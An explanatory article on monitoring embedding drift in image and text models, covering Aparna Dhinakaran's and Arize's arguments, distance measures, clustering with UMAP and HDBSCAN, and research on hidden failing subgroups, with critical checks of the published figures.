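# Aparna Dhinakaran on Monitoring Embeddings and Drift in Unstructured Data

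## Why image and text models need their own monitoring

A machine-learning model can start making more mistakes after release, even if nobody changes it, because people begin to use it on inputs unlike those it learned from. Engineers therefore monitor models in use by comparing incoming data with older data and, where they can, checking the model's answers against the right ones. Aparna Dhinakaran has argued since 2022 that this usual routine fails for models that work on images and text. She co-founded Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems. The monitoring company Dynatrace now owns Arize, as Daws (2026) reported in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*. Her profile page on Arize's site, *Aparna Dhinakaran*, lists earlier engineering jobs at Uber, Apple and TubeMogul.

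In *Getting Started With Embeddings Is Easier Than You Think*, Castillo and Dhinakaran introduce embeddings with the example of a chatbot that passes patients' questions to the right hospital department. Its engineers train it on past questions, which form the baseline, the reference data for later comparison. The questions patients type once the chatbot is in use are production data. If hay fever comes up in 1% of baseline questions but 10% of production questions by May, the mix of inputs has changed. Engineers call such a change between baseline and production data drift.

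The patients' questions are text, which is unstructured data, as are images and audio, while tables with named columns are structured. A model cannot do arithmetic on a sentence, so it first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred. Inputs the model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. "Sprained ankle" and "swollen foot" share no words, yet a good model places their embeddings near each other. Embedding drift is drift that engineers measure on these numbers rather than on the words or pixels.

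### Why the usual drift measures need columns

Arize's software uses the population stability index (PSI) as one of its main drift measures for tables. The finance industry adopted it as a key measure, and Arize describes how it works. An engineer sorts the values of one column into bins, works out the share of the baseline in each bin (p) and the share of production data in the same bin (q), and adds up one term per bin:

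PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Arize's example is a column that records what loan applicants want the money for. "Medical" rises from 2% of applications to 8% and adds 0.06 × ln 4, or about 0.083, to the index. "Vacation" falls from 23% to 17% and adds 0.018. Both shares moved by six percentage points, but the medical share quadrupled, and the logarithm gives more weight to the larger proportional change.

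Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p × ln(p / q), compares the two datasets in one direction only, so its value changes if they are swapped. Arize's *KL Divergence* describes this as a drawback for troubleshooting. PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each dataset with the average of the two. This avoids a weakness of PSI and KL divergence, whose formulas fail when a bin is empty, as Arize's *What Is JS Divergence (JS Div)?* explains.

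All of these measures need bins that many inputs share and that mean the same thing in both datasets. Sentences don't provide such bins. Almost every product review is unique, so if each review is its own category, two batches of reviews have practically no bins in common. PSI and KL divergence then fail on the empty bins. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite, but it is at its maximum, ln 2, whether the second batch covers a new subject or the same one. Arize considers around 50 to 100 distinct values ideal for PSI.

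Images are hard to monitor for a different reason. An engineer could bin a pixel's brightness across ten thousand photographs, but the pixel in row 40, column 112 has no fixed subject. It shows apple in one photograph and table in the next, and its value changes if the photographer steps to the left, even though nothing of interest has changed. In *Measuring Embedding Drift*, Dhinakaran and Lopatecki describe a model that learned from pictures of single apples and then receives pictures of fruit baskets. You can't tell from any single pixel's value how many apples a picture contains.

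Dhinakaran and Lopatecki, Arize's other founder, slightly overstate their case when they conclude that PSI and the two divergences "do not apply to unstructured data". A team can compute columns from the data, such as average brightness, text length or detected language, and run PSI on those. A language column would immediately catch a sudden influx of Spanish. Their stronger, practical argument is that nobody can list in advance every way in which images go wrong (the article mentions blurred, spotted, darkened, rotated and cropped ones), let alone every new object or topic. Embeddings are useful for detecting the changes that nobody thought to make a column for.

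### The argument of 2022

In a press release on June 30, 2022, Arize (2022) announced its first product for monitoring embeddings. In the launch article, *Monitor Unstructured Data with Arize*, Dhinakaran wrote that teams working with unstructured data were "shipping models blind". Having people label each input with the right answer is expensive, so teams often label only about 0.1% of their data. After release, patterns appear that were not in the training data. If teams don't monitor drift or performance, nobody notices these patterns, and the model's results get worse.

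Dhinakaran gives the example of an online shop whose model, trained on English reviews, sorts product reviews into positive, neutral and negative. Some time after release, the monitor shows embedding drift rising. A UMAP plot, which maps the embeddings in two or three dimensions, shows a cluster of production reviews where there are no training reviews. Someone clicks on the cluster and finds that the reviews are in Spanish, so the team can retrain the model with Spanish included. The shop is a product demonstration, and Dhinakaran gives no accuracy figures for it.

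An example with invented numbers shows how the shop could have missed the problem. Suppose 95% of reviews are in English and the model gets 92% of those right, while 5% are in Spanish and it gets 40% of those right. Overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 40% = 89.4%, only 2.6 points below the accuracy on English reviews, even though the model does little better on Spanish reviews than guessing among three options. Accuracy over all reviews is an aggregate metric, one number computed over all the data, so a small group has little effect on it. The drop equals the group's share times the gap in accuracy, here 5% of 52 points. Even if the model got every Spanish review wrong, overall accuracy would be only 4.6 points below the accuracy on English reviews.

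The shop also needs labels to calculate accuracy. If the team labels a random 0.1% of 10,000 incoming reviews, it has ten labelled reviews. With 5% of reviews in Spanish, the chance that none of the ten is Spanish is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Ten labels are also too few to reliably detect a 2.6-point fall in overall accuracy, because the standard error is nearly ten points.

This result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. The press release repeats it, but also quotes Dhinakaran describing labelling teams "looking at around 1% of the data", ten times as much. At 1% the shop has a hundred labels, five of them expected to be Spanish, and the chance that none are falls below 1%. Overall accuracy would still be uncertain by about three points, so the average would not clearly show a problem, but anyone who read through the errors would probably see what some of them had in common.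 Both figures also seem to describe labelling for training, and the calculation assumes that teams label production data at the same rate.

Neither number comes from a survey. Dhinakaran credits the launch article's points to "conversations with clients and top ML teams", and the article introduces a product that Arize sells as the remedy. The arithmetic of averages is still correct, but outside evidence is needed to show whether real models contain groups that fail as badly as the Spanish reviews in the invented example.

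### Failing groups in medical images

Researchers in medical imaging had documented such groups three years before Arize's launch. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) used the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases which may affect a model's performance. Its most worrying case is a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not.

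The model had an AUC of 0.87 over all cases. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. In the same study, a model for hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four.

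The failing groups in both examples were in the test data from the start, so neither example involved drift. The study supports Dhinakaran's point that a good average can hide a group on which the model does badly, but it is not evidence of how often new groups appear after release.

The radiologist found the drains by eye, but Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tried to find failing groups automatically. They trained one classifier to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays, and another to detect malignant skin lesions. An algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 groups, using embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, together with the classifier's predictions. Accuracy was around 90% on most X-ray groups but less than 60% on some. The skin lesion classifier was right on only 5%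 of the images in one group of 738. When the researchers divided the same images by recorded attributes such as sex and age, they found no groups that bad.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of 223,228 chest X-rays in a follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, again keeping 22,281 for testing. This time they reported sensitivity as well as accuracy, tested the differences between groups for statistical significance, and used the recorded attributes to describe what the images in each group had in common. The collection is unusually well annotated, so it was a fair test of whether the recorded attributes could describe the groups.

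| Division of the test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity (share of enlarged hearts found) |
|---|---|---|
| None (all images together) | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 17 groups by recorded attributes | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| 15 groups found by the algorithm | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.98 |

The worst group's accuracy of 0.61 is less damning than it looks. The algorithm uses the classifier's predictions, so it can group images simply because the classifier labeled them positive. It did so with this group, where the classifier reported an enlarged heart in nearly every image and was right about 61% of the time. That is a high rate of false alarms, which an ordinary count of errors would also reveal. A group with an unusual share of men with a high body-mass index is more interesting. Its accuracy of 0.89 is slightly above average, but the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it (give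 or take ten points). Grouping by prediction may partly explain this too.

A test with known answers gives stronger evidence. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that both tended to appear with disease in the training data. The algorithm had no record of the marks but still separated the four possible combinations. Its groups revealed gaps in accuracy that an analysis by one known mark had missed.

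### Failing groups in tables

Models that work on tables have hidden failures as well. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) examined a model that uses health records to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. Its AUC was a nearly perfect 0.986 across 60,998 patient encounters, but only 0.81 for the 562 patients with both anemia and a nonspecific lung disease. The researchers picked 91 attributes, mostly diagnoses, and used an algorithm to search for combinations of up to three on which the model did badly. It found 13 groups. Nine were defined by more than one attribute, so checking one column at a time would have missed them.

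Drift measures that check one column at a time have a similar gap. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reports a trial on 20 data streams in five families. PSI, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence detected none of the shifts in four of the families, while several tests that examine the variables together detected every shift in all five. This is expected when each variable keeps its own distribution and only the dependence between variables changes. PSI can therefore miss a harmful change even in the kind of data it suits best.

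Unlike tabular data, images and text lack ready-made columns for dividing them into groups. Subbaswamy and colleagues had 91 named attributes to search, and their result was a phrase any doctor can read. A folder of X-rays or reviews may have only a handful of such attributes or none, and the one that matters may be missing. Early methods for finding failing groups relied on recorded attributes, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), and later ones cluster learned representations (embeddings) because the right attributes may not be in the data.

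Embeddings are an imperfect substitute because their columns have no names. Several of the 15 X-ray groups of 2026 remained partly or wholly unexplained, and two with similar recorded attributes differed by 24 points in sensitivity. Embeddings also don't always separate the cases that matter. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered their chest X-ray model's internal features, drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same procedure produced little separation, with metal hardware appearing in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a possible reason. Training tends to make deep networks less sensitive to variation that is irrelevant to the task, so a subtle difference in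 how a hospital takes its images may degrade a model's performance while barely changing its embeddings.

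## Measuring drift with the distance between average embeddings

In *Measuring Embedding Drift*, Dhinakaran and Lopatecki measure drift as the distance between the average baseline embedding and the average production embedding. The short version on Arize's blog names Lopatecki as co-author. The formulas and experiments are in a longer version, which Arize published without a byline or date.

### Choosing the embedding

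A neural network produces a new list of numbers at each layer, so a team must first choose which list to monitor. Dhinakaran and Lopatecki prefer the output of the last layer before the production model classifies the input. The classification depends on these numbers, so a change in them is more likely to indicate a problem. In a vision transformer, an image model that divides a picture into patches, the equivalent is the vector that enters the final classification step.

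Teams that can't access the model's layers or don't want to modify a working system can instead run the inputs through a general model, such as the language model BERT, and monitor its embeddings. This is easier to set up, but the embeddings describe only the data, not how the production model handles it.

The preferred option, embeddings from the model's own last layer, can miss changes in topic. A classifier can learn to separate positive from negative clothing reviews without encoding much about the product, so its last-layer embeddings may barely change when the shop starts selling medical devices. BERT's embeddings would probably change a lot. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the shift between two datasets depends on how one represents them. A team that wants to detect new topics as well as likely errors has reason to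 monitor both kinds of embedding.

### Two distances and two experiments

The average of a set of embeddings is its centroid. For n embeddings, x₁ to xₙ, it is

x̄ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

If ȳ is the centroid of the other dataset and j runs over the positions in the list, the two distances are

Euclidean distance = √( Σ (x̄ⱼ − ȳⱼ)² )

Cosine distance = 1 − (x̄ · ȳ) / (‖x̄‖ × ‖ȳ‖)

Here x̄ · ȳ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in x̄ and ȳ, and ‖x̄‖ is the length of x̄. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the centroids. If the production centroid becomes twice as long but keeps its direction, the cosine distance does not change.

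Arize's *What is Embedding Drift*, in the company's current documentation, works through an example with three vectors in one sample and two in the other. The centroids are [4, 5, 6] and [5, 4, 2], so the Euclidean distance is √(1 + 1 + 16), or about 4.24. The cosine distance is about 0.12. *Measuring Embedding Drift* explains the Euclidean formula in words but omits the step of squaring the differences. Without that step, the differences in this example (−1, 1 and 4) add up to 4, and the distance is √4, or 2. If the two samples swap places, the sum is −4, which has no real square root.

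Dhinakaran and Lopatecki chose Euclidean distance after testing many measures they describe as "fairly complex". In the first of two experiments, they mixed in a kind of production data that was absent from the training set. The distance rose even though many of the new embeddings overlapped with the old ones. In the second, the added data formed a separate group, and the distance grew as they added more of it. Cosine distance reacted more sharply as drift increased, while Euclidean distance was more stable across experiments.

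The article shows these results in charts, without a table of scores or a count of false alarms, and gives no results for the complex measures it rejects. The charts show that the distance rises when unfamiliar data arrive, but not how small a change the distance can detect or whether another measure would have done better.

Cosine distance reacts more sharply than Euclidean distance partly because of its formula. For a small angle θ, cosine distance is about θ²/2, so doubling a small sideways shift of the centroid doubles the Euclidean distance but roughly quadruples the cosine distance. This sharper reaction doesn't make drift easier to detect, because squaring exaggerates random fluctuations along with real changes.

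To make alerts more reliable, Dhinakaran and Lopatecki suggest drawing several samples of embeddings, computing the distance for each, and applying the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test compares the share of distances in each of two sets that falls below a given value, and uses the largest gap between the two shares. At the 5% level, a gap of about 0.19 is significant with 100 distances in each set, and a gap of about 0.02 is significant with 10,000.

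Those cut-offs assume that the distances are independent. If an engineer draws all the samples from the same 1,000 inputs, the samples overlap, and 10,000 of them contain no more information than the 1,000 inputs. By drawing more samples, the engineer can make almost any chance difference look significant, so the p-value is unreliable. A permutation test avoids this problem. The engineer shuffles the inputs between the two datasets many times, recomputes the distance each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original distance.

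### What the average can't show

Suppose a share p of production data comes from a new group whose centre lies at distance D from the baseline centroid, while the other inputs stay as they were. The production centroid then moves by

shift = p × D

A group that makes up 5% of the data and lies at a distance of 10 from the rest moves the centroid by only 0.5. The centroid therefore dilutes the effect of small groups, just as overall accuracy did with the Spanish reviews. Unlike accuracy, though, it can be calculated without labels.

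Some changes don't move the centroid. If two equally large groups appear at the same distance on opposite sides of it, they cancel out. If the embeddings spread out evenly around the same centre, for instance because customers start asking both simpler and more unusual questions, the distance also stays at zero. *Monitoring Input Drift When Your Inputs Aren't Tabular*, a blog post on these blind spots, adds another case, in which existing groups drift in opposite directions.

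### How sample size changes the distance

Even without drift, two random samples have slightly different averages. Let V be the total variance of a dataset's embeddings, meaning the variances of all their coordinates added together. For samples of n and m inputs, the expected squared distance is

E[distance²] = (true shift)² + V₁/n + V₂/m

The table applies this to embeddings of 768 numbers, each with a variance of 1. The standard version of BERT produces embeddings of this length. Each distance is the square root of the expected squared distance.

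| Inputs in each dataset | Distance with no drift | Distance with a true shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.75 | 1.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

With 500 inputs in each set, sampling noise largely hides the previous example's new group. If the coordinates vary independently and follow a normal distribution, an alarm that goes off in 5% of comparisons when there is no drift would detect this group slightly less than half the time. Coordinates of real embeddings are usually correlated, which makes the distance fluctuate more and the group harder to detect.

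A large baseline removes only the baseline's share of the noise. A shop might have a baseline of 50,000 reviews and receive 5,000 reviews on a weekday but 500 on a Sunday. Even if customers wrote the same things every day, the distance would be about 0.41 on weekdays and 1.25 on Sundays. Arize's documentation warns that "low volumes of data are not reliable for calculating drift" and advises users to widen the time range or add data. In its own worked example, the two samples are so small that, given the spread within them, the distance expected from chance alone is about 7.3, more than the 4.24 it calculates.

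Statisticians have known how to correct for this since at least 1996, when Bai and Saranadasa used the total variance in the data to offset the noise terms, according to *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (2010). Subtracting the estimated noise keeps days with few inputs from looking like drift on average, though individual results on those days still vary more.

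### Setting an alarm

A distance of 1.25 has no meaning by itself, because the scale depends on the embedding model and the amount of data. Data-quality tools that offer the measure let users define their own thresholds, according to the survey *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025). A team can find a sensible threshold by drawing many batches from the baseline, each as large as a normal production window, and measuring the distance between each batch's average embedding and that of the remaining baseline data.

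Evidently AI, whose monitoring product competes with Arize's, uses the 95th percentile of such distances as its default threshold for small samples. With one check a day, that threshold produces about 18 false alarms a year. The 99th percentile produces about four but misses more real drift.

Past production periods often give a more realistic threshold than random batches from the baseline because they include ordinary differences between weekdays or seasons. In *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, Bruin (2025) sets the threshold at the mean distance over a set of early periods plus a fixed 1.5 standard deviations. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about 7% of periods without drift will exceed this threshold. Bruin's threshold can also adapt to recent distances, which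 reduces false alarms but may let slow drift raise the threshold.

*Monitoring Input Drift When Your Inputs Aren't Tabular* recommends an alarm when the centroid moves by substantially more than σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single coordinate. This threshold is far too low because it ignores the number of coordinates. With 768 coordinates, the usual movement is about 28 times σ/√n, so the alarm would go off constantly.

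The same post rightly advises teams that change the embedding model to run the baseline through the new model and calculate a new threshold. A new model assigns different numbers to the same inputs, so the distance from the old baseline centroid can jump even if the data haven't changed. This makes Dhinakaran and Lopatecki's preferred embedding more work to maintain, since retraining the production model usually changes its last layer, while a fixed copy of BERT produces the same embeddings for years.

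### Other ways to compare embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect changes that leave the centroid in place. It uses a function k, called a kernel, that gives two embeddings a similarity score of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

MMD² = (average k within production) + (average k within baseline) − 2 × (average k between the two)

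*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs of embeddings, a common choice. If the datasets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

For example, if every baseline embedding is at 0 on a line, and half the production embeddings are at −1 and half at 1, then both centroids are at 0 and the centroid distance is zero. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 1 within the baseline, about 0.57 within production and about 0.61 between the two, which gives an MMD² of about 0.35.

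If k is the dot product u · v, MMD² is the squared Euclidean distance between the centroids. Dhinakaran and Lopatecki's measure is therefore the simplest version of MMD. The fuller version compares every pair of inputs, which takes much longer on large datasets, and it still needs a threshold that accounts for sample size. The median rule for σ can also work badly if the datasets differ on a much smaller scale than the overall variation in the data, as might happen when a small, tight group appears.

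Another solution is to use clusters as the bins that PSI needs. An algorithm divides the baseline embeddings into clusters. The engineer then assigns each production embedding to the nearest cluster and compares each cluster's share of the production embeddings with its share of the baseline. Two new groups on opposite sides of the centroid would increase the shares of different clusters instead of cancelling out.

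A domain classifier is a model trained to tell baseline embeddings from production embeddings. An engineer calculates its AUC on inputs it hasn't seen. The higher the AUC, the easier the two datasets are to tell apart.

Evidently AI compared this method with Euclidean distance, cosine distance, MMD and a test that checks each number in the embedding separately. It converted Wikipedia comments, news articles and food reviews into embeddings with BERT and an older model called FastText, and gradually increased the share of one category, such as toxic comments. It repeated the tests after compressing each embedding to 30 numbers.

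Evidently AI recommends the domain classifier as the default because its results were consistent across embedding models and its score is easy to interpret. It considers Euclidean distance useful for tracking the size of drift over time but says that setting thresholds takes some experimenting. On the food reviews, where neutral and positive comments have similar embeddings, Euclidean distance was less sensitive, and checking each number in the embeddings separately detected no drift. The company says that this is not academic research, but others can check the results with its published code, while Arize's article offers no way to check its results.

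The two companies also tested different changes to the data. Dhinakaran and Lopatecki added data that the training set lacked, while Evidently AI made a subtler change by adding more of a category that was already there. Neither comparison settles which method is best for a small new group.

Evidently AI's suggested AUC threshold of 0.55 would miss such a group. If 5% of production inputs are entirely new and the rest match the baseline, even the best possible classifier can do no better than chance on the other 95%. Its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The new group would have to make up 10% of production inputs for the AUC to reach 0.55. With 5,000 test inputs from each dataset, chance moves the AUC by only about 0.006, so the threshold could be much lower.

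The classifier may also help diagnose drift. Evidently AI's course page *Monitoring embeddings drift* describes the inability to trace the cause as a limitation, since the numbers in an embedding have no names. But every embedding belongs to an input that someone can read, and the reviews that the classifier most confidently assigns to production are a good place to look for new material.

Bruin compared two kinds of measures. Vector-based ones, such as Euclidean distance, compare new embeddings with a running average. Distribution-based ones, such as KL divergence, compare the distribution of each number in the embedding and average the results. Bruin took 4,000 texts from each of three collections, shuffled a growing fraction of the words in each sentence, and used six language models to produce the embeddings. With a quarter of the words shuffled, the vector-based measures reached 0.72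 on a normalized scale and the distribution-based ones 0.28. With half shuffled, the scores were 0.90 and 0.62. The vector-based measures rose early and then leveled off near the top of the scale, so they could hardly distinguish moderate from severe drift.

This saturation may be specific to shuffling words, which changes every text at once. When a new group joins otherwise unchanged data, the centroid moves in proportion to the group's share. In Dhinakaran and Lopatecki's second experiment, the distance grew as they added data.

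Bruin also trained a recommendation model on early Amazon fashion reviews and tested it on later ones, up to 2023. On average, the vector-based measures crossed the warning level of 0.25 87 days before the model's AUC began to fall, and the distribution-based measures crossed it 34 days after the decline began. The vector-based measures also gave more false alarms. Part of the 87-day lead probably comes from using the same warning level for both types of measure. The vector-based scores rose much faster in the shuffling test, so 0.25 was harder for the distribution-based measures to reach. A lower level for those measures might have given an earlier warning.

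### When drift and accuracy disagree

All of these methods measure whether inputs have changed, but teams usually care whether a model has become worse. Guan and Zhou (2026) tested the connection in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, using a model that looks for tumours in microscope images. They compared baseline data from three hospital sites with the same type of scanner to data from two sites that used other scanners. They divided each drift score by the typical score for batches from the baseline sites.

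| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in the model's AUC | about −0.25 | about +0.03 to +0.05 |

Mahalanobis distance is a version of Euclidean distance that accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. By this measure, drift was twice as large at site 5, where the model did slightly better than before, as at site 4, where it did much worse. An alarm on any of these scores would have gone off at both sites. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches per site, but batches from one site share a scanner and a staining method, so the study effectively contains two cases. That is enough to show that a large drift score doesn't imply a loss of accuracy, but too few to show how often large drift scores and accuracy losses fail to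 occur together.

The model's confidence was a better guide. Guan and Zhou measured it as the average distance of the predicted tumour probabilities from 0.5, which requires no labels. Confidence fell in every batch from site 4 and rose in every batch from site 5. A team could use embedding drift as a first warning and then check whether confidence has dropped.

Drift scores for single inputs have weaker support. In 2023, Chang, Halder and colleagues pointed out in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* that nobody had validated existing measures of text drift as predictors of performance on individual examples, although practitioners often used them that way.

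Accuracy can also fall when the inputs haven't changed. Bruin distinguishes virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, from real drift, in which the right answers change. Suppose the hospital from the first example moves its allergy clinic from dermatology to the ear, nose and throat department. Patients ask the same questions, so their embeddings don't change and the centroid distance doesn't rise. The chatbot keeps sending hay fever patients to dermatology with the same confidence, and the hospital will only find out by checking the chatbot's answers against the right ones.

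## Finding the group of inputs behind the drift

A rise in the distance between average embeddings shows that production data have changed, but not which inputs changed. To find them, an engineer plots individual embeddings and looks for groups that the baseline lacks. Arize built this procedure into its commercial platform and its open-source tool, Phoenix.

The engineer clicks a point on the distance chart where the line rose. The software samples production embeddings from that time and baseline embeddings, projects both into two or three dimensions with UMAP, and groups the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. Phoenix then sorts the clusters by their excess of production data, largest first, according to Arize's *Embedding Details*. In a Phoenix tutorial on image classification, copied on the site Glama, the top cluster consists almost entirely of production images. The engineer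 looks through them to work out what they have in common. Colouring the points by correct and incorrect predictions, or by a recorded attribute, can help with this.

The next step depends on the cause. If the cluster contains Spanish reviews, the engineer exports it for labelling, and the team retrains the model. If it contains blurred photographs from one faulty camera, the team should repair the camera first.

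### How UMAP and HDBSCAN work

In the 2023 conference talk *Understanding UMAP and HDBScan*, Francisco Castillo of Arize interviewed Leland McInnes, who maintains both algorithms. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones. McInnes compares these to islands that appear at different sea levels, since one cluster may be much denser than another. The algorithm estimates the density around each point from the distance to its nearest neighbours. It then lowers the required density step by step, records which groups appear and merge, and keeps the groups that last longest. It leaves points outside these groups unassigned, whereas k-means, a common alternative, puts every point in a cluster, including stray ones.

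Density is hard to estimate in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, because the same number of points fills less of the space as dimensions increase. McInnes considers about 50 dimensions the practical limit for HDBSCAN, and UMAP grew out of his attempts to get around that limit.

UMAP first links each embedding to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. It then places all the points in a few dimensions and moves them repeatedly until the layout settles. Linked points attract each other, while all points repel each other. The layout is meant to keep neighbours together, so the axes of the plot have no meaning of their own.

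| Setting | What it controls | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours (UMAP) | How far UMAP looks around each point | More of the broad structure, less fine detail |
| Minimum distance (UMAP) | How tightly points can sit together in the plot | Looser groups, which are harder to cluster |
| Minimum samples (HDBSCAN) | How cautiously HDBSCAN treats stray points | More points remain unassigned |
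| Minimum cluster size (HDBSCAN) | The smallest group that counts as a cluster | Small groups disappear |
| Cluster selection epsilon (HDBSCAN) | The distance within which clusters merge | Fewer, larger clusters |

McInnes advises trying several values for the number of neighbours to see whether the plot changes much. For clustering, he sets the minimum distance as low as possible and usually finds that a minimum samples setting of 5 to 10 is enough. He chooses the minimum cluster size after looking at the plot.

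UMAP's documentation shows the benefit with images of handwritten digits, each of 784 pixels. When a simpler, linear method reduced the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN assigned only 17% of them to clusters, though it got almost all of those right. When UMAP reduced them to two dimensions, HDBSCAN assigned 99%, and agreement with the true digits was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce. Handwritten digits are an easy case because they fall into ten distinct classes, whereas customers' questions may not divide so clearly.

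McInnes warns that UMAP can only give the best approximation that fits into a few dimensions, which may not be good enough for a particular dataset. HDBSCAN is conservative about grouping points into clusters, but it works only from UMAP's output, so it can't correct the approximation if UMAP has placed unrelated points close together.

Arize's support staff told a user, Shery, that Phoenix runs UMAP again on the combined baseline and production data each time someone selects a new period. The same baseline review can appear in a different place in each plot, so a cluster that seems to move between March and April may not have changed. This doesn't affect the distance chart, because Phoenix calculates it without UMAP.

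### The cluster drift score

Arize's platform gives each cluster a drift score. In Arize's *Embedding & Cluster Analyzer*, −1 means that a cluster contains only production data, 1 means only baseline data, and 0 means equal amounts. Arize lists these values without a formula. The simplest formula that fits them, with B baseline points and P production points, is

inferred score = (B − P) / (B + P)

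Arize shows a cluster with 55 baseline points and 16 production points, which has a score of (55 − 16)/(55 + 16), or about 0.55. The inputs in that cluster have become rarer in production. A new topic would have a score near −1.

If the formula is right, the score is easy to interpret only when the two samples are the same size. On a low-traffic day with 500 production points and 2,500 baseline points, a cluster without drift would score about 0.67.

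Small clusters also get extreme scores by chance. If the samples are the same size and nothing has changed, a cluster of ten points will still contain eight or more production points about 5% of the time, which gives a score of −0.6 or lower. In a plot with 40 such clusters, about two would reach that score, and sorting would put them at the top.

Phoenix appears to reverse the direction of the scale. A copy of its code schema on Glama describes the drift ratio as production points divided by baseline points, so a higher number means more production data. Read literally, that description gives a ratio of 16/55, or about 0.29, for Arize's example. Engineers who use both products should check which end of the scale means new data.

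### How small a group the plot can show

Arize lets users plot 300 to 2,500 points from each dataset. If the sample is random, the expected number of points from a new group is the group's share of production data times the sample size.

| Group's share of production data | Points in a sample of 300 | Points in a sample of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3 | 25 |
| 5% | 15 | 125 |

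A problem that affects one input in a thousand therefore contributes two or three points even to the largest plot, too few to form a cluster. With a minimum cluster size of 10, a group must make up about 0.6% of production data to have a 95% chance of supplying enough points in the largest sample. In the smallest sample, it must make up about 5%. Even then, HDBSCAN finds the group only if its points lie close together.

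Within these limits, the plot can show groups that are too small to set off the distance alarm. A group that makes up 1% of production data barely moves the average embedding, but it could appear in the plot as a cluster of 25 production points and no baseline points, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A team that opens the plot only after the distance has risen will miss such groups, so it makes sense to check the clusters on a regular schedule too.

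### A test with hidden anomalies

In 2023, Dhinakaran and Brown, who runs the company Decision Patterns, tested the procedure by hiding groups of synthetic anomalies among real rows of California house values from the 1990 census. They wrote out each row as text, in the form "The [column name] is [value]", and gave it to a language model. They ignored the model's reply and kept only the embedding. Arize's software projected the embeddings with UMAP, clustered them and compared the clusters with reference data.

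The experiments varied the share of anomalies from 1% to 10%, the number of altered columns from one to four, and how close the altered values were to the middle of their usual range. Values near the middle are hard to detect because each looks normal by itself. The published results are for 2% anomalies with four altered columns and values near the median. The procedure found the anomalous group in all five repetitions, with these results for individual rows:

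- accuracy, the share of all rows classified correctly: 97.6%
- precision, the share of flagged rows that were anomalies: 84.0%
- recall, the share of anomalies that the procedure flagged: 89.4%

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because if 2% of rows are anomalies, a program that flags nothing is 98% accurate.

The three figures also don't fit a share of 2%. Let a be the share of anomalies. The procedure misses 0.106a of all rows, and a precision of 84.0% implies false alarms of 0.894a × (1/0.84 − 1), or about 0.170a. Together these errors must equal 2.4% of rows:

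0.276a = 0.024, so a ≈ 8.7%

With 2% anomalies, the same precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 99.4%. Perhaps the figures come from a selected period in which anomalies were more common, but Dhinakaran and Brown don't explain the difference. In their introduction, they also give the accuracy as 96.7%, possibly with two digits swapped. They say there that false positives and false negatives are about equal, but the published precision and recall imply 1.6 false positives for each false negative.

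A precision of 84% and a recall of 89% would still be useful for finding rows to inspect. However, the design favoured the method because the anomalies resembled one another in four columns and so formed a group, which scattered errors would not do. Dhinakaran and Brown don't compare their results with clustering the numeric columns directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model helped.

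### The case against reading clusters from plots

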